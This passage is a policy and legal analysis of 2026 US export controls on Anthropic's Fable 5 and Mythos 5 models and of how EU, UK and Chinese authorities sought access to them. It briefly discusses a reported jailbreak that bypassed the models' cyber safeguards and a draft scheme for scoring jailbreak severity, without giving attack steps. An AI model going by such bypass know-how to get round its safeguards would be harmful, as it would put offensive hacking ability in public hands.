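Four days earlier Lutnick had reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, Axios reported. Anthropic wrote that it hoped the arrangement might be the start of a template for global coordination. It made no comparable commitment to any foreign government.

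### The case for the order and the case against it

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's account with a fuller one from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that the administration issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused its request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model.

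Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave access only to routine defensive work. It tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones could also identify them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested, even the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration. If Anthropic is right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did not keep this ability from Chinese intelligence, which already had it in a Chinese model.

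Anthropic ran these tests on its own product and had a strong interest in the result, but the government published no evidence to the contrary. Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency.

The government's stronger argument concerned what the bypass might lead to. Only Fable 5's safeguards keep the public from using Mythos 5's hacking ability, so a small gap in them is a good reason to search urgently for larger ones. It is a weaker reason to withdraw the model before that search, especially since no developer can make safeguards that never fail. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

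The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score very low for added ability. A foreign regulator who hears that a model's safeguards have failed can ask the same four questions.

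Critics also objected to how the government made the decision. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. In July he confirmed to a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and said that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they do not have to approve a letter like this one. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". The missing review mattered to allies because the State Department was the agency most likely to ask how the order would affect them.

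Members of both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policy was being made through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the agency's policies instead of funding more enforcement.

Some critics suspected that the administration was using the law to hurt a company it disliked, a view included in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The suspicion is reasonable, since the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, celebrated the June order. But later events look more like improvisation than a campaign against one firm. The administration lifted the controls within three weeks and, in the meantime, asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, to hold back its own model.

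### How export law reached the models

Lutnick's order depended on four legal steps.

1. **The statute.** The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. Lutnick cited a section that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.
2. **The rules.** BIS applies the statute through the Export Administration Regulations. Part 744 of these rules restricts exports because of who will use them or for what purpose. Lutnick relied on section 744.22, which deals with military-intelligence uses and users in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia.
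3. **The letter.** Part 744 allows BIS to inform one company, privately and in writing, that a stated export now needs a licence. An is-informed letter binds the company at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires.
4. **The people.** A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as well as any organisation not incorporated in the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to such a person inside the country, the law treats this as an export to the person's home country. This is a deemed export.

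Under the fourth step, the licence requirement still applies if a foreign official flies to San Francisco to test the model on the company's own machines, an arrangement that otherwise suits cautious developers.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department regularly uses letters like this one to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. But section 744.22 covers named countries and military intelligence, while Lutnick applied it to every foreign person worldwide, including Canadian nurses and British regulators. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for its fears, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

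### Whether answering a prompt exports anything

When someone in Toronto uses Fable 5, they send text to Anthropic's servers and receive text back, while the model stays where it is. Whether Anthropic has exported anything depends on what the government is trying to control. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model.

The weights are the clearest case because they are the technology itself, and sending them abroad would be an export in the ordinary sense. But users never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's own foreign staff.

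The models' answers could fall under the rules, which define technology to include information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Detailed instructions for building attack software might qualify. However, Lutnick did not identify any controlled items that the models helped people make, and he restricted the models as a whole, including for ordinary uses such as recipes and homework.

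The order's legal basis is weakest for restricting access, which is what it actually did. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code, and those opinions were still on its website in June. Under a 2016 rule, technology is not released merely because someone could access it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS authority over remote use. The bill would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that authority.

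The government's best reply is that some of a model's ability can cross the border through distillation, in which a foreign company asks the model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation to reverse engineering object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rules on deemed exports leave out object code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a chatbot one. Distillation is also a better argument for stopping suspicious customers who send millions of questions than for excluding every foreigner.

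The critics have the stronger legal case, but no court settled the matter in June. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, leaving the court little to decide. The next developer to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty and will probably comply first, because guessing wrong can bring criminal penalties.

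Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could take a more orderly route by adding models above a stated technical threshold to a temporary category on its published control list. Every developer would then know in advance which models were affected. BIS would still have to show that remote use counts as an export.

BIS issued a rule on remote access in November, but it covers computer chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement depends on the hardware and how a data centre uses it, so the rule doesn't settle whether letting people abroad query a model counts as exporting it.

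### The voluntary framework and GPT-5.6

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's first letter. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Section 3 directs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and design a framework around it. Developers may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies and give the government access up to 30 days before release. They may also work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

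The first case involved OpenAI, which had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. After it previewed the model to officials, they asked for a limited launch, and OpenAI released it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". OpenAI described the limit as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the planned date, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

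In mid-July CNBC reported that companies would need Washington's approval before bringing partners into a model launch, under a new programme called Gold Eagle. Constantin (2026) notes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that this would cover both Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. An official denied it in a statement carried by Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*, saying that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

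CNBC relied on unnamed sources, so the later arrangements are better evidence. Anthropic's joint reviews with the US government, which began in October, cover only applications for its Specialized tier. So by the autumn the government had a clear role in approving the most dangerous uses of Mythos, but apparently not every customer.

The administration finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to an authority abroad because a developer that has joined the framework may have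 agreed to limits that its foreign partners have never seen.

The administration's more public effort concerns companies' internal controls. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a self-regulatory plan built around independent audits and internal controls. The companies agreed to deadlines on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which also reports that the accord is nonbinding. They are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives January dates for control standards and board reviews. Auditors could eventually produce reports useful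 to foreign authorities, but none of these deadlines gives those authorities a right to see anything.

As of early December 2026, the licence requirement of 12 June is no longer in force. Lutnick's order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so he would have to send a new letter to restrict Mythos 5.2, and nothing since June suggests that he has lost the power to send one.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

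The executive order says it does not create a licensing requirement, but people disagree about whether developers can in practice release a frontier model without permission. Comparing the arrangement with an ordinary licence makes the disagreement easier to judge.

| Part of an ordinary licence | US arrangement in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A legal duty to get permission | None; the executive order disclaims one |
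| A standard to meet | A classified benchmark and an unpublished framework |
| An official who decides | In practice, for GPT-5.6 in June and July |
| A penalty for going ahead without permission | Possible export controls |
| Reasons, deadlines and a right of appeal | None made public |

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the voluntary programme was in practice an involuntary preapproval system, and cited the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. The Center for American Progress, a think tank on the other side of American politics, reached the same conclusion in August. It worries that a president could approve a friendly company's model and block a competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election, without outsiders knowing.

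Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, gave the best evidence that the programme is hardly voluntary. Asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, he said his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model whose developer ignored the order's pathway, and that the industry was now aware of them, S&P Global reported.

Lutnick's letter, however, came two months before the framework was finished, so it cannot have been a punishment for refusing to join. OpenAI's limited launch lasted less than two weeks. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reads the order as firmly rejecting an approval agency for AI, and sees value in a government benchmark that can measure when a model has become dangerous.

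"De facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6. It is harder to say whether the term still fits in December, because outsiders cannot read the framework or count the releases that went ahead unchanged. The secrecy is a fault either way, because developers can prepare for a standard if it is published and challenge the reasons for a decision if they receive them in writing.

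Many of the critics accept that a government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic asked for such a power in the same statement that attacked the June order, provided that Congress creates it through a fair and transparent process. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards, and the Center for American Progress would allow temporary restrictions subject to disclosure and court review. Such a law would help American developers more than foreign authorities, who would have no vote on it and perhaps no right to appeal. Allied governments could ask now for the law to include an exemption that lets named testing institutes keep their access while a restriction is in force.

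### Telling a legal bar from a request or a choice

When a developer refuses a foreign authority access and cites its own government, it may mean that the law forbids access, that officials have asked it to refuse, or only that it would prefer to consult them first. If the law forbids access, the company needs a licence to grant it. If officials have made an informal request, the company can still grant access, though doing so may hurt the company. If the company is making its own choice, it can change its mind at any time. The events of 2026 include examples of all three.

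| Restriction | What was operating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview kept from the public, April | Anthropic's choice | Anthropic announced its own reasons and cited no order |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 closed to foreigners, 12 June | Legal bar | A signed letter citing statutes and penalties |
| The same models closed to Americans, 12 June | Anthropic's choice, made under pressure | Lutnick's order did not cover Americans |
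| GPT-5.6 limited to selected partners, 26 June | Informal request | OpenAI said the government had asked, and cited no order |
| Any delay in returning Mythos 5 to foreign partners after 30 June | Request or choice | Anthropic no longer needed a licence |

The last case is the easiest to misread. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the controls had ended and, in the same post, that it was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more domestic and international partners. US law no longer blocked access for foreign partners, but one that was still waiting in July could reasonably have assumed that it did.

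An authority can usually work out which kind of restriction it faces by asking a few questions:

- What is the legal basis? A company under a bar should be able to give the date, the provision and the models covered. Is-informed letters are private, but Anthropic disclosed its letter within hours of receiving it.
- Who else has lost access? A bar on foreign persons applies to customers and employees as well as governments. If companies in Britain can buy a model but a British testing institute cannot test it, a general export ban is not the explanation.
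- Has the company applied for a licence? Under a bar it can do so, and it can show the authority the application. A company responding to a request has nothing to apply for.
- What does the home government say? Its officials may refuse to answer, but a written statement that no order exists rules out a bar.

These questions are useful for judging cases like AISI's in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access first.

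Requests are the hardest kind of government intervention to prove. Officials can describe them as friendly conversations, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill has reason to keep quiet. After Kessler's testimony, a developer may also interpret a polite question as a threat. That pressure excuses a short delay, but the company still made the decision and should be ready to explain it. A foreign authority should also complain to the government that made the request, since that government may be the only party able to withdraw it.

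### What a developer can still do for an authority abroad

While a legal bar is in force, a developer should not give a foreign authority any access to the model, even through supervised tests on the developer's own premises. Its first obligation to the authority is to explain, the same day, that access has stopped, which law requires this and which models the law covers. An agency in the middle of scanning a hospital network needs to know whether to wait or switch to another tool.

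The developer can then apply for a licence. The June order required a licence but did not rule out granting one, and two weeks later Lutnick exempted a list of organisations. An application to give a testing institute access would be stronger if it named a handful of testers, the machines they would use and an end date for access. If the developer has not applied after a few weeks, the authority can fairly treat the continuing lack of access as partly the developer's decision.

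A developer can still safely describe in general terms what the model can do, name the kinds of systems at risk and say when it plans to release a new version. It needs legal advice before sending working exploits or detailed technical findings, because a government that treats a model's answers as controlled technology could object to sharing those too. A warning that an urgent patch is coming carries much less risk.

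Americans can also do some of the testing. An order against foreign persons would not by itself stop CAISI, or the US citizens on METR's staff, from examining a model and giving the foreign authority their conclusions without the sensitive details. AISI and CAISI have already tested Kimi K3 together, so they have some practice in comparing results. The foreign authority would have more than the developer's word, though it would be relying on someone else's work, and CAISI is part of the department that imposed the ban.

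A developer that receives an informal request has more freedom than one bound by law, so it owes the foreign authority more. It can ask officials to put the request in writing, give a reason and set an end date. It should tell the foreign authority that the request exists and must not present it as a legal prohibition. If it complies, it can offer a substitute for access, such as a summary of its own tests or a briefing from its engineers. When the restriction is the company's own choice, citing the government does not explain it, and the authority is entitled to the company's actual reasons.

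A US order does not cancel duties under other countries' laws. A company could receive a demand for testing under the EU's AI Act while a letter from the US government forbids it to comply. It should tell both governments about the conflict immediately, because only they can resolve it.

Much of this is easier to arrange in advance. An access agreement can require the developer to report any government restriction within a day, state its legal basis and restore access when it ends. The authority should keep a second tool ready for work that cannot stop, since Anthropic's customers lost both models on a Friday evening without notice. Developers can also record which users are foreign persons under US law. That would demand a lot of the millions of people who use a public model like Fable, but it is much more realistic for Mythos, whose users Anthropic already vets. Those records would let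 Anthropic obey an order to block foreigners without cutting off Americans who are repairing widely used software.

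## How disputes over access have ended

The two main disputes of 2026 ended in partial access. By 10 September ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Claude Mythos 5, 156 days after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, but it did not have the newer version 5.1. AISI, which had tested Mythos Preview in the spring, did not get version 5.1 either. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked American developers to keep new models from AISI until US officials had tested them. On 11 October a British newspaper reported that the White House had changed its mind. A Chinese request for access failed. As far as anyone has reported, no authority got access through a legal power.

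### The EU and Mythos, April to June

The European Commission spent April and May talking to Anthropic, but what it asked for is unclear. Schaefer reported that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 May that it had been trying to get access for weeks. When a Bloomberg journalist asked at the same briefing whether the Commission had requested Mythos, Regnier avoided the question, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Without a dated, written request, outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came from Anthropic's reluctance and how much from the Commission's slowness to ask.

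Members of the European Parliament were more impatient than the officials. In May, 30 of them from six political groups wrote to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen to demand access for ENISA, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing on 6 May, but the company declined because of the short notice. Lucilla Sioli, who runs the AI Office, told the committee that her talks with Anthropic had not produced access. Another senior Commission official, Despina Spanou, warned against reducing the problem to one model. She wanted governments to finish the basics, such as writing the EU's network security directive, NIS2, into national law. LaCasse cites a count that 21 of the 27 member states had done so, which means the other six could improve their defences without waiting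 for access to a model.

OpenAI changed the negotiation by volunteering access to its own models. According to *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model* (Newman and Figueiredo, 2026), it planned to give the AI Office both GPT-5.5 and its security version, GPT-5.5-Cyber. European companies were already using GPT-5.5, including Deutsche Telekom, the Spanish bank BBVA and Telefónica, according to Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos so OpenAI rides to the rescue*. GPT-5.5 was also a serious substitute for Mythos Preview, since it had matched that model's first result on AISI's simulated company network.

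The Commission welcomed the offer before it had decided who would use the model. Regnier named ENISA, the AI Office and DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department, as possible recipients. "One step at a time," he said, as quoted in Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). He had no details when Politico asked how these bodies would keep the model safe. A developer that worries about leaks will want to know which office, people and machines would handle its model, and the Commission could not provide this information in mid-May. This was a weak position for an institution that was asking another company for an even more sensitive model.

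At the end of May, Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to learn more about Mythos and ask for access to it. Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) had reported the plan beforehand. After the meeting, Anthropic invited the Commission to arrange access for ENISA. On 1 June, Bloomberg reported that ENISA would be the first EU body to join Project Glasswing.

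Anthropic's offer depended on the EU first setting up a mechanism with suitable safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The article cites an ENISA official who confirmed that the agency did not yet have active access. A source close to the talks told Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, that the priority was now to agree terms for secure access. So on 1 June ENISA had a promise of access in principle, although many headlines implied that it already had access.

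### From the promise to the first tests

ENISA waited another 101 days. The US export order of 12 June is the obvious explanation, but it covers less than a fifth of that time:

- From 1 to 12 June, 11 days, no order was in force and the two sides were still negotiating terms.
- From 12 to 30 June, 18 days, Anthropic needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to any foreign person.
- From 30 June to 10 September, 72 days, Anthropic no longer needed a licence, and ENISA still had no confirmed access.

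The 72-day delay probably had several causes. Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government before extending Mythos 5 beyond approved American organisations. The nature and scope of ENISA's access were also in dispute for months, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) likewise describes hard bargaining over how far ENISA could use the model. Anthropic declined to comment, and the Commission spoke only of constructive collaboration, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay was due to Anthropic, the EU or the US government.

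Private companies that had joined Glasswing early were much better off during the 18 days of the order because they still had Mythos Preview, the older model. Two of them, Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, confirmed that they had kept access. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) describes ENISA as cut off. ENISA seems to have lost a promise of access rather than a tool it was using, since its own official had said shortly before that it had no active access.

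Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter did not name the older model, Mythos Preview, so on its face the order did not stop Anthropic from giving ENISA that model in the meantime. Anthropic may have had good reasons not to try, since the government had just threatened it with criminal penalties and officials would probably have seen this as evasion. An authority in the same position should still ask about older versions, because a model from two months earlier can find many flaws in a government network.

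Virkkunen also took the matter to the White House. In Brussels, Parliament finally got its hearing with Anthropic on 14 July. The company sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff, which annoyed some committee members who had wanted someone who could answer for its dealings with governments. This account comes from *Anthropic’s EU Hearing Exposes a New AI Risk*, a blog post by Captain Compliance, which sells compliance software, so it deserves some caution. If it is accurate, Parliament missed the chance to get useful commitments, such as a deadline for telling a European agency about a new American order. An engineer can explain what a model does but can rarely promise anything on the company's behalf. A committee that wants commitments should list its questions in the invitation and ask for a witness with authority to answer them.

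On 10 September Regnier announced that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Techzine reported that ENISA could use the model only for defence. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already released to a group of American organisations. The Next Web pointed out that neither side had disclosed which configuration ENISA had. If most of its filters were on, ENISA's version might refuse work that another Glasswing member's version would do.

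OpenAI gave ENISA access much faster than Anthropic did. ENISA had already received GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. It then got GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release on 3 September. The comparison is slightly unfair to Anthropic, because OpenAI was adding a model to an existing arrangement with ENISA while Anthropic was negotiating its first. The Commerce Department had also never put OpenAI's models under an export order. Now that Anthropic and ENISA have terms, the fair test of Anthropic will be how long ENISA waits for the next version of Mythos.

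### Whether the AI Office got access

No public statement shows that the AI Office itself has had access to Mythos or to OpenAI's models. Regnier's announcement, reported in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), names only ENISA. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to the AI Office in May, but when the Commission listed what had arrived by September, it named ENISA as the recipient.

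This matters because the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, has to check developers' claims, and ENISA does not. ENISA's access is for defensive use, which doesn't obviously allow it to attack Mythos's safeguards on the AI Office's behalf or to pass on what it learns about them. So, as far as is known, the access the EU has gained does not let it examine Mythos to check the developer's claims.

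ENISA got access through a negotiated agreement that Anthropic could have declined. The Next Web wrongly presents this as one of the first examples of the AI Act at work, and cites Article 55 as the source of the regulators' power. The power to test a model is in Article 92, and nobody has reported the Commission using it.

The Commission may have had practical reasons to put ENISA first. The agency already handles sensitive information about unpatched flaws, and Anthropic already had a programme for defenders that ENISA could join. A company worried about the AI Act would also be more comfortable giving access to a cybersecurity agency than to the office that enforces the Act. But the AI Office has enough safety staff to run a small evaluation, and an Article 92 request would settle whether it can get a version of the model without filters.

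### The UK loses and regains early access

AISI began the year with better access than any other foreign authority. But in September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged the lack of access.

The probable reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the fullest summary, adds that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos 5.1 had said only that the model was available to a set of US organisations and that the company was coordinating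 with the government to add international partners. A British official reading that in early September could not have told whether the obstacle was a law, a request or Anthropic's own preference.

It was a request that both companies could legally have refused, since nobody has reported a licence requirement or a letter from the Commerce Department. But they had seen from the June order what the government could do to a company that displeased it.

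A senior official gave Politico two reasons. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and to review the models first "because they're American companies". The first reason has some merit for a restricted model like Mythos 5.1, because a few weeks' priority would let American organisations repair their networks before anyone else could find the same flaws. But AISI's testers are few, they work for a close ally, and their tests don't slow down repairs in the United States. The second reason explains who has the power to decide, but it isn't evidence that the decision makes anyone safer.

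The request made even less sense for the public models it affected. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) identifies them as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. Once a model is on general sale, AISI can buy access like any other customer, and so can criminals in Britain. The request instead deprives AISI of the unfiltered version and of testing time before launch, when the developer can still fix what testers find. Both companies' customers also lose, because one fewer team has looked for faults.

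The dispute seems to have ended quickly. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request and that developers could again share models with AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carries the Reuters version, in which neither the administration nor the companies had responded, so the only source for the reversal is one newspaper's report. The 17 days between the stories about the request and its reversal reflect when the press learned of each. The request predated the first story, since the official described it as policy for every new frontier model and Anthropic had apparently followed it with Mythos 5.1.

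Later test results support the Telegraph's account but don't quite prove it. By early December AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which is newer than any model in the September dispute. It had also run Mythos 5 with its safeguards off, which would have been difficult without Anthropic's help. So AISI is working with American models again, but the results don't establish that it had access to them before release, which is what the dispute was about.

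The reported reversal only removed an objection. It did not oblige OpenAI or Anthropic to share anything with AISI, and the White House can make the same request about the next model without publishing anything.

### The Chinese request

Anthropic refused a Chinese request for access to Mythos, made through a member of a think tank. The company's own rules bar it from serving China, and the US government would almost certainly have objected as well.

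A government can use an intermediary to find out whether a company would grant access without openly asking for it, but this is a poor way to obtain anything. The company can treat the approach as a private enquiry, the government can deny having made it, and neither has to explain itself afterwards. A direct request from a civilian cybersecurity agency for warnings about flaws in particular products would have been harder to dismiss, and Anthropic could have granted it without supplying the model. Chinese hospitals and power stations run much of the same open-source software as those elsewhere, and they benefit when Anthropic reports a flaw to its maintainers.

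By December China no longer needed the request to succeed, because the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with Mythos 5 on AISI's tests. The refusal probably delayed Chinese users' access to this level of ability by some months. Those months helped defenders elsewhere, so the refusal was reasonable, but refusing a similar request for a Mythos 5-class model today would achieve very little.

### The cases compared

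| Case | Who wanted what | Who could agree | What they obtained | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU and Anthropic | The Commission, seeking access for an EU body | Anthropic, with a US licence also needed from 12 to 30 June | Mythos 5 for ENISA, for defensive use and without 5.1 | 156 days from Glasswing's launch, 101 from the reported promise |
| EU and OpenAI | OpenAI offered; the Commission chose the recipient | OpenAI | GPT-5.6-Cyber, then GPT-6 Astra, for ENISA | About a week from GPT-6 Astra's release |
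| UK and the White House | AISI, seeking evaluation access before release | OpenAI and Anthropic, under pressure from the White House | Reported end of the White House's objection | 17 days between the two press reports |
| China and Anthropic | A think-tank member, seeking access to Mythos | Anthropic, which does not serve China | Nothing | No access |

Legal power did less to secure access than the Commission had predicted. In May Regnier said that once the AI Office's powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got Mythos if it needed to. But Anthropic made its offer in May, before the Commission could compel anything, and gave access to ENISA, the one EU body without powers over it. Britain also had no powers over Anthropic, and it got access first. The AI Act's most likely effect was to make a settlement more attractive to Anthropic, because a company that expects to face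 a regulator for years has a reason to settle early. ENISA got access 39 days after the powers began, but no published evidence shows how much more attractive they made a settlement, and The Next Web notes that the Commission has not said whether pressure produced the agreement.

Competition probably helped the EU in May. After weeks of meetings without a result, Anthropic invited ENISA in within three weeks of OpenAI's offer. Regnier had used the contrast, telling reporters that OpenAI's approach would be an ideal outcome for the Anthropic talks too. But Anthropic was also about to expand Glasswing abroad, so ENISA might have got in anyway. Competition did not shorten the wait over the summer. ENISA already had a good alternative from OpenAI, which made waiting less harmful and perhaps made finishing the deal less urgent.

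Diplomacy best explains the British case, largely because the other explanations don't fit. AISI had no legal power, both leading developers had received the same request, and 17 days is too short for the models to have become ordinary. Britain had access to the right people, because Prime Minister Andy Burnham met President Trump at the United Nations on 22 September, two days before Politico's story. AISI had also tested Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI, so the American side stood to lose a capable partner. Public embarrassment may have contributed, as may a change of mood in Washington, where the president's new AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models.

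Time had the largest effect on what authorities received. ENISA got Mythos 5 when 5.1 was already in use in the United States, and AISI's December tests used Mythos 5 when 5.2 was the current version. On 6 October, 26 days after ENISA's access became public, Anthropic opened Mythos to applicants through its Cyber Verification Program. A dispute that had occupied a commissioner, a parliamentary committee and two delegations was now handled through an application process. An authority that only wants to scan its own systems can often wait for access to open in this way, but one that has to judge the newest model before it spreads can't.

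### What excluded governments can do meanwhile

Woodward and Rogoyski propose several remedies for countries that depend on foreign models. The most important are guarantees of access, open-weight models and pooled capability. They wrote before Kimi K3.1 Pro was released, before ENISA gained access and before the White House asked for models to be kept from AISI, so the autumn's events test their advice.

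Proponents of guaranteed access want governments to negotiate standing assurances like those for energy supplies, with published criteria for restrictions, consultation in advance, exemptions for allies and remedies if access stops. The June order shows that exemptions are feasible. Two weeks after his first letter, Lutnick exempted a list of American organisations, and he could easily have added ENISA or AISI. A guarantee would also have helped in September if it had set a maximum length for the American review. Thirty days would be a natural limit, since the June executive order already envisages giving US officials early access for that long.

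Such a promise is only as reliable as the government that makes it. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier models to GPS. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it afterwards, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. A president who fears an imminent attack will probably restrict a model before consulting the treaty. A country seeking a guarantee may also have to make concessions. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted limits on its technology cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States. A guarantee is still worth having, because a government that breaks one usually calls to explain, and in June most allies received neither a call nor an explanation.

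A contract with the developer is easier to get. In it, Anthropic can promise to give prompt notice of any restriction, to keep an older model available where that is lawful, and to hand over stored work if access ends.

**Open-weight models.** The second proposal has held up best. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, and to keep one open-weight model as a fallback. Governments would store the weights themselves and own enough computing power to run them, because a foreign government can close a hosted service as easily as it closed Mythos. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Open models were clearly behind on cyber tasks when they wrote, but Kimi K3.1 Pro has since made up most of the difference.

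The main difficulty is hardware. Moonshot recommends serving Kimi K3 on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models. A national agency could manage that, but most hospitals and towns could not, so a government would have to run the model as a shared service. Its security staff would also have to trust a Chinese model with sensitive code. Running the model on isolated machines prevents it from sending anything out, but people still need to check its patches, since it could overlook a flaw or introduce one. There is also some political risk. In July the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and founders and companies lobbied against the idea. Such restrictions would affect a government less if it had already downloaded the weights.

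An open model can almost completely replace access to a closed model for defending networks, so agencies that do this work should set one up as a fallback now. It can't replace access for evaluation, because testing Kimi K3.1 Pro won't show what Mythos 5.2 can do or how well its safeguards hold. A testing institute can still practise on an open model so that its tests are ready the day a closed one arrives.

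**Pooled capability.** Sharing costs makes sense for testing and running models but very little sense for training them, at least for small countries. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips, the typical scale for frontier training in 2026, costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Isambard-AI, Britain's best public AI supercomputer, draws about 5 megawatts. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a national programme for evaluation and training specialists at tens of millions of dollars a year, which several small countries could share.

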